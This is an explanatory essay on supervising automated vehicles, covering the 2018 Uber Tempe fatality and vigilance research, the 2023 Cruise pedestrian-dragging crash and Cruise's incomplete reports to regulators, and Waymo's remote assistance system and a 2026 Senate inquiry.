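On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driving seat, was supposed to watch the road and step in if the software made a mistake. Unlike DART's ground staff, who had no way to send a command, she could take over at any moment by braking or turning the wheel.

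The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on a route Uber's test cars had covered about 50,000 times.

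### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's software tracked objects using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the class to infer a likely goal, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane, and combined this with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.

Every time the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. A single position doesn't show which way an object is moving. The software treated objects in the class "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

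The distances in this table are calculated from the recorded speeds. They agree with the NTSB's own estimates to within about three metres.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Distance left (metres) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | 110 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | 102 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | 82 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the new class had no history |
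| 3.9 | 44.8 | 76 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | 74 to 52 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | 50 | Bicycle | Stationary, because the history was lost again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | 48 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | 28 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
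| 1.2 | 43.2 | 22 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | 4 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Less than 1 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | 39 | 0 | | The car hits Herzberg |

The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds only because it was approaching a planned right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

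Herzberg's movement should have been easy to predict. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cross one of Tempe's lanes in about three seconds. Software that had stored all her positions could have calculated that she was heading into the car's path, even without identifying her as a pedestrian.

The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because its designers had included that goal only for pedestrians at crosswalks. Uber could have foreseen this specification error, since it trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

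### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make a test car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed a delay called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking force faster than a set limit, the software held off braking for one second. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator was supposed to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

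After the delay, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

The one-second delay attracted a lot of attention, but the limits on braking probably mattered more. The distance a car needs to stop is:

*stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)*

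In police tests at the crash site, the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had 22. Immediate full braking might just have saved Herzberg. At Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 27 metres, and under the other limit the brakes would have taken more than a second to reach even that force. With both limits in place and no delay, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

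The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for prioritising conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

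### What an attentive driver could have done

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the crash, about 74 metres from the point of impact. The NTSB thought that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg before then, because drivers on a bend tend to look along their own lane. After the bend, nothing blocked the view, and investigators who visited at night found the street lighting good enough to see someone crossing.

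From about 45 mph, the car needed 22 metres to stop. A driver who saw Herzberg at the end of the bend therefore had 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to start braking. One who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped about 22 metres short of her.

The NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds for a driver to react after the bend, apparently by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the 3.9 seconds available. This method is cautious because a braking car takes longer to cover the remaining distance. By either calculation, an ordinary driver who was watching the road would have had a good chance of preventing the crash.

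A monitor's task is harder than a driver's. A driver knows that the car will not stop unless they brake, but someone supervising a self-driving car may see a pedestrian, expect the car to slow down as it usually does, and lose time before realising that it will not. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, cites research showing that people supervising highly automated vehicles respond more slowly than drivers. If a supervisor had started braking three seconds after the bend, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph.

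Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, when the car was roughly 18 metres away. Even if she had braked fully then, the car could not have stopped in time.

### The operator and her supervisors

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one loop later. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds.

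Accounts agree that Vasquez was not watching the road but differ on what she was looking at. Sperling (2018) reported in *Fortune* that Vasquez's Hulu account had streamed the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes before the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity at that time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

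Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, although Uber denied that cost was a factor. Managers wanted operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

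Uber banned operators from using phones and had cameras that could have shown whether they complied. But its managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed hers. Another supervisor said, "We didn't want the operators thinking that we were just spying on them."

Even with only occasional checks, Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. One of those dismissed, Adam Caplinger, had reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in a car. Managers then showed him a video in which he kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember doing. Another, Flavio Beltran, had designed the poster in Uber's garage that warned operators not to use their phones. Both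 men told Wired that they would not have taken their photographs with a second person in the car.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers about the test cars. He wrote that some operators seemed poorly trained and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He recommended a much smaller fleet and a second operator in each car.

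### Why people miss rare failures

Psychologists had studied this kind of work for 70 years. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals during long watches. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. The volunteers missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Most of the decline happened within the first hour.

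Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in the essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better machines do not remove the problem. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. They then ask a person to supervise the machine and take over in situations the designers could not automate, even though that person now gets less practice doing the task by hand. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

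Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor an automatic system while they are busy with something else. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on target and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed.

For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of faults, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system noticed only about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changing system noticed about 82%. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the missed faults.

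So people can monitor a machine well, at least for a short time, but automation complacency sets in once the machine seems predictable and they have other tasks to do. Even the more reliable system in this experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, far more than Vasquez encountered. On the night of the crash, her car had prompted her to take over once in 39 minutes.

The NTSB cites other research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Better software can therefore sometimes make supervised driving more dangerous. Suppose a test car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and its operator catches 90% of them, leaving ten. Engineers then halve the number of mistakes, but the operator relaxes and catches only 70% of the remaining 50, leaving 15. These figures are invented, but operators told Wired that concentrating had been easier in the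 early days, when the cars often did something alarming.

Automation complacency seems to explain Vasquez's behaviour better than Mackworth's results do. Mackworth's volunteers tried to watch the clock and gradually got worse at it. Vasquez's show started streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that trip cannot explain why she put it on. She had already completed the route in self-driving mode about 70 times, and it seems more likely that these uneventful trips had led her to believe that looking away was safe. Patriot crews also had long quiet periods, but they were watching the screen when the software made its mistake.

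### Who was responsible?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

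Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that after Uber removed the second operator, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That same month, a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

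Green agrees with most of the NTSB's analysis but is astonished that it named Vasquez as the probable cause. The agency had accepted that people are very bad at monitoring reliable machines and that Uber had given her this task. He thinks accident investigators tend to name the last person who could have changed the outcome as the cause. Uber had years and enormous resources to prevent the crash, whereas Vasquez had a few seconds. Green also considers it nonsense to expect anyone to concentrate on the same monotonous road for 73 circuits.

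Green is right that the choice of probable cause reveals little about how to prevent the next crash. If Uber had replaced Vasquez and changed nothing else, the new operator would still have worked alone in the same predictable car, with supervisors who rarely checked. Uber had already caught 18 operators, which suggests that the behaviour was not unique to Vasquez.

His argument is less convincing as a complete defence of Vasquez. Attention can wander involuntarily, but starting a television show before a drive is a choice, and one her employer had prohibited. Most of the research concerns people who were at least trying to do the task. It supports the claim that Uber should have expected lapses like hers, but Vasquez could still be partly responsible for her own.

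Green also argues that the car should have prompted Vasquez to take over at least five seconds before the collision, when it could not identify the object ahead. Such a prompt would have been a sensible addition. It is essential in systems that let drivers stop watching the road, but Uber had told its operators to watch constantly, with their hands hovering over the wheel. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to respond to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez was already supposed to be watching the road before it sounded.

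The NTSB states that it does not assign blame, but the term "probable cause" still influences how people understand a crash because it sounds like a verdict on the most important cause. Describing Vasquez as the last safeguard to fail would have been just as accurate, and would have led more naturally to the question of why Uber had removed or weakened the other safeguards.

### Cameras, shifts and second operators

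Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with several new precautions. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Caplinger's experience suggests that such a camera can detect habits people do not notice in themselves.

Whether a chime would have prevented the Tempe crash depends on how soon it sounded. Vasquez looked down six seconds before the impact. A chime three seconds later would have left her about 1.8 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking, which might have been enough, but waiting four seconds would have left her about 0.8 seconds, which was probably too little. An earlier chime would interrupt more harmless glances at the mirrors or the tablet, and operators might learn to ignore it. Eye tracking also cannot show whether someone is paying attention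 to what is in front of them.

The reports to supervisors may have been more valuable than the chime. Vasquez had repeatedly looked down for more than half an hour, so a supervisor who received these reports could have contacted her well before the crash. If her earlier trips were similar, Uber could have found the problem weeks earlier.

Uber also limited operators to four hours in the driving seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Previously, they could drive for up to ten hours and had to take a break only after four and a half. The change was sensible but would not have helped in Tempe, because Vasquez had been on duty in the car for only about 45 minutes. Mackworth's results suggest attention can decline within half an hour, so a rule based on vigilance alone would require much more frequent changes of operator.

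Finally, Uber restored the second person. The operator in the driving seat now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary, while the person in the passenger seat used the tablet and acted as a second monitor. If each missed 30% of hazards independently, they would both miss the same hazard only 9% of the time. In practice their lapses would often coincide, because both see the same dull road and know that they rarely need to intervene. They might also distract each other, or each rely on the other to watch. Still, an operator would find it much harder to watch television unnoticed with a colleague in the car, and this alone might have prevented the crash.

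Several of Uber's other changes made the car less dependent on the operator's attention. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and let its own software brake hard even when that could not fully prevent a collision. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided Herzberg.

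Uber also reduced its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph and restricted the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The Volvo can stop in about 7 metres at 25 mph, compared with 22 at 45 mph, which helps even when neither the software nor the operator is performing well. However, Uber could no longer test its cars on faster roads.

The NTSB thought the second operator and the new cameras only began to correct the failures in supervision. It recommended that developers of self-driving cars submit a safety plan, including measures to keep operators attentive, before testing on public roads, and that federal and state authorities assess these plans.

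### Drivers of partly automated cars

Millions of private drivers now have a task similar to Vasquez's. Their cars can steer and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch constantly and take over when the system makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Uber was aiming for Level 4, in which a car drives itself without supervision under specified conditions, but during testing its operators had to be as watchful as Level 2 drivers.

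The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. After the Florida crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention and alerting them when they were not.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined a much larger number of crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes show that the problem in Tempe also affects drivers in their own cars. Determining whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving would also require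 comparable figures for the distance driven with and without it.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the company's more advanced Full Self-Driving system had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. But such errors are hard to correct, because a supervisor may have only a second or two to stop a car that is running a red light.

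A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 may be a further example. *Tesla Driver Who Plowed Into Texas Home Was Allegedly Using 'Autopilot' Feature* (Gil, 2026) reports that a Tesla Model 3 drifted off the road and hit a brick house at high speed, killing Martha Avila, who was in her mid-70s and inside the house. The driver told the authorities that a driver-assistance system was engaged. His statement alone does not establish that the system was engaged or that it caused the crash, and the car's recorded data would be much better evidence.

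Private drivers have fewer protections than Uber's operators had. Nobody gives them three weeks of training, limits their hours or reviews recordings of their driving, and they often travel alone. Of Uber's remedies for inattention, the camera is the easiest to build into a private car. It can trigger reminders to look at the road, and the car can slow down and stop if the driver does not respond. Emergency braking that stays switched on and limits on where the system will operate are more dependable, because neither requires the driver to notice anything.

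Google once let employees commute in its self-driving cars. It told them to watch the road and be ready to take over, but some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or fell asleep on the highway. According to Wired, Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided in 2013 to develop cars that would not need a human driver. The project later became Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driving seat and get advice from people working remotely.

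## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then drove about six metres with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had been running robotaxis with nobody at the wheel since 2021, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe had an operator who could brake. Staff in Arizona could connect to Cruise's cars, but nobody watched each one continuously.

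Cruise (2024) published a long report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the crash, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not working for Cruise, combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) and judged the car's performance more harshly.

### The crash

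The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Cruise car's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | She enters the crosswalk. | 5.5 |
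| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. | 13.5 |
| 4.7 before | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. | 15 |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. | 17.6 |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is 6.5 metres from the point of impact. | 18.4 |
| 0.25 before | The software orders the car to brake and steer right. | 19.1 |
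| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her. | 18.6 |
| 1.78 after | The car stops. | 0 |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. | Rises to 7.7 |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good. | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police considered that driver "most at fault" but also cited the pedestrian.

The Cruise car sped up the whole time the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. However, the software checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other.

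Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car's impact would have been enough. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left the software 2.1 seconds to respond. Exponent estimates that human drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time, but a computer should respond much faster.

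### Why the car moved again

Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The second movement resulted from a wrong conclusion about the collision, a rule that was unsuitable for the real situation, and a mistake in a map:

1. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg.
2. The collision software relied on this incomplete tracking and placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact.
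3. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated a side impact as less severe and instructed the car to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software therefore looked for another place to stop.

The software would have responded the same way if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. It could still move the car after hitting a possible person, as long as it located the impact at the car's side.

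The car could have dragged the pedestrian up to 30 metres. It stopped after six metres because her body resisted its motion and its wheels turned at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person under the car.

Such a manoeuvre is intended to bring the car to a safe state, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term overstates the safety of this state, since it refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the least dangerous option. A stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another collision, so clearing the lane is usually sensible, but staying still is much safer when a person is under the car.

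The better choice depends on what has just happened, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that one in 20 impacts with an unidentified small object leaves a person under the car, and that waiting 30 seconds in a city lane causes another injury one time in 10,000. Driving off immediately would then endanger someone 500 times as often as waiting. After a scrape with a lorry on a motorway, the chance of a person being underneath might be one in a million and the risk of a second crash one in 1,000, so pulling over would be better.

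The software could have responded correctly without detecting the woman under the car. It only needed a rule to stay still after hitting a possible person until somebody had checked. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have preferred quick pullovers because the public and the city had criticised it for cars that got stuck and blocked traffic. That criticism was reasonable, but making sure that nobody is under the car is worth blocking a lane for half a minute.

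### What the remote staff could see and do

The car sent a three-second video of the collision to Arizona within seconds. According to Koopman, remote staff connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still pulling over. Notes from Cruise's interviews record that one operator saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and that another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply.

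The staff could not have prevented the second movement, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, and could hardly have shortened it. An operator who connected at five seconds and needed 1.5 seconds to understand the scene and send a command would have acted at 6.5 seconds, but the car began its final stop at 5.8 seconds. If the car had continued for the full 30 metres, a quick operator with a stop button might have spared the pedestrian much of the remaining distance.

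Cruise's remote advisers gave the cars information about their route but did not drive them. After the crash, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Gizmodo (2023) reports that a session typically took place every four to five miles, often because a car had requested help before it was clear that it needed any.

Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* adds that Cruise had about one agent for every 15 to 20 cars and that staff answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds. At those rates, an agent would spend roughly 30% to 80% of the time helping individual cars, leaving little time to watch the others for trouble.

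A three-second response is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough for deciding whether a stationary car should move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Since one operator apparently saw the woman on the bonnet, the staff would probably have kept the car where it was. The car should have been designed to wait for their decision before moving.

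Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver might have slowed down before the first impact, though the Tempe crash shows that this depends on the driver paying attention. The dragging would have been easier to prevent, because even a bored driver is likely to notice a collision. A driver who pressed the brake within 1.8 seconds and held it down would have kept the car still.

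The remote staff were useful once emergency crews arrived. The crews spoke to them through the car and told them to make sure it did not move again. But there is no sign that anyone working for Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

The remote operators' observations also did not reach the people managing the incident. Cruise's response team initially classified the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it to the most serious category. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer who had looked at the remote assistance data told colleagues that the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise had spoken to the operators, who were contractors, before an internal review more than a week after the crash.

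### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. That day Cruise met an adviser to San Francisco's mayor, the federal safety regulator NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and a group of city transport, police and fire officials. In each meeting, its staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, but not to mention the dragging unless somebody asked.

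In the first three meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise explained what the officials might have missed. In the last meeting, the video played properly, and the city officials noticed the second movement, asked to see it again and questioned Cruise about it.

NHTSA received the full video a few hours after its meeting, but its rules also required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's first report omitted the dragging, and its second, a week later, stated that there were no updates. A paralegal had prepared both with little supervision. Cruise included the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM had urged it to do so.

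DMV officials did not believe that Cruise had shown them the full video on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played it or tried to, although a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The firm thought Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in words, whether or not it showed the full video.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it to the city the day after the crash, which supports this conclusion. However, notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting describe the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior staff knew that this was incomplete.

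The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview any regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that the firm's report presents the company as favourably as possible. That seems sensible for the findings on intent, which depend heavily on what employees remembered and chose to say.

Even an honest mistake would have weakened public oversight, because regulators cannot watch every robotaxi and depend on companies to report what went wrong. If the DMV did not know that a car had moved with a person underneath, it had no reason to ask why. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of pedestrians underneath a car or beyond its immediate surroundings. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning a very unusual situation. The cars carried passengers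 for another three weeks.

A repeat during those weeks was unlikely. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports Cruise's estimate that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. But the estimate is very uncertain, and Cruise should not have been the only organisation able to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

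### The suspension, the recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver in California. It said the crash raised doubts about how the cars would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to mention the second movement had made it harder to assess the cars' safety. Cruise could still test with a human driver on board. Within days, it stopped driverless operations in its other cities.

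In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA said the defect could make a car try to pull over after a crash, when moving further might injure someone. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

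The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Fortune (2024) reported in January that Cruise could be fined $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000 instead. Even the larger sum was small compared with the company's operating costs. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, were also investigating.

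GM restarted limited driverless testing in Houston in October 2024 but gave up on the robotaxi business that December. Mathews (2024) reported in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* that this left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis. Koopman had argued earlier that Cruise had to stop operating mainly because of its poor disclosure, more than the crash itself. Financial losses probably also contributed to the final closure. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise lost $435 million between July and September 2024 and $791 million in the same period of 2023, which ended two days before the crash.

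## Waymo's robotaxis, 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, was expanding while General Motors was giving up on Cruise. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and had about 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026 and nearly 4,500 by November. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February the cars drove more than four million miles a week and gave more than 400,000 rides. As at Cruise, nobody watches each car continuously, and people help mainly when a car's software requests it. This saves a great deal of labour, but it depends on the software detecting when it needs help.

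### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is advice given from a distance to a driverless vehicle, which keeps control of its own driving. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, describes the procedure:

1. The car's software finds a situation ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could proceed confidently.
2. The request goes to a free agent with the right training for that type of question.
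3. The software keeps control of the car and continues to work on the problem. It resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.
4. The agent looks at the scene and answers the question, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
5. The software compares the advice with what the car's sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

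In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the software had detected a cyclist who was about to cross it. The car waited until the cyclist had gone.

Agents cannot steer the cars. The closest Waymo has come to remote steering is a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

An agent is therefore in the loop only while a car waits for an answer. The car's software determines when this happens, and the agent normally sees a junction only after the software has sent a question about it. This is a major difference from a safety driver, who can look at the road at any time. The operator in Tempe could have seen Elaine Herzberg by looking up, whatever the software had concluded about her.

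Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars in its fleet. If the cars average 25 mph, driving four million miles a week takes 160,000 hours, so about 950 cars are on the road at an average moment, or 14 per agent. Giving each of those cars its own monitor would take roughly 14 times as many people.

About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

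The median one-way signal delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 1.7 metres during the shorter delay and 2.8 metres during the longer one. The agent takes much longer to read the question, look at the scene and reply. Waymo says only that the total averages "a matter of seconds". In five seconds, the same car would travel 56 metres.

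Waymo does not expect agents to prevent collisions. In a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, for example, the agent could not have helped before the impact. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school and ran into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped almost immediately. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services, which Cruise's staff apparently failed to do in 2023, and later directed the car to the kerb.

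### Senator Markey's investigation

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies that operate driverless or partly supervised vehicles, asking how their remote staff worked. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, presents the findings.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of the cars' performance, because the software resolves most requests itself. May Mobility, a smaller company, said the figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead people.

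They have a point about the raw number of requests. But Markey also asked how often a person's input changed what the vehicle was going to do, which is a much better measure of how far it depends on people. It would be even more useful to know how often that input was wrong. Companies worried about competitors could give both figures to regulators in confidence.

Markey also objected to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, and it required them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey called this an "unprecedented safety risk". Waymo replied that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, retrains them every six months and reserves the most complex tasks for its American team.

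The companies' figures for signal delay varied widely:

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US centres, 250 for centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to person, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figures given |

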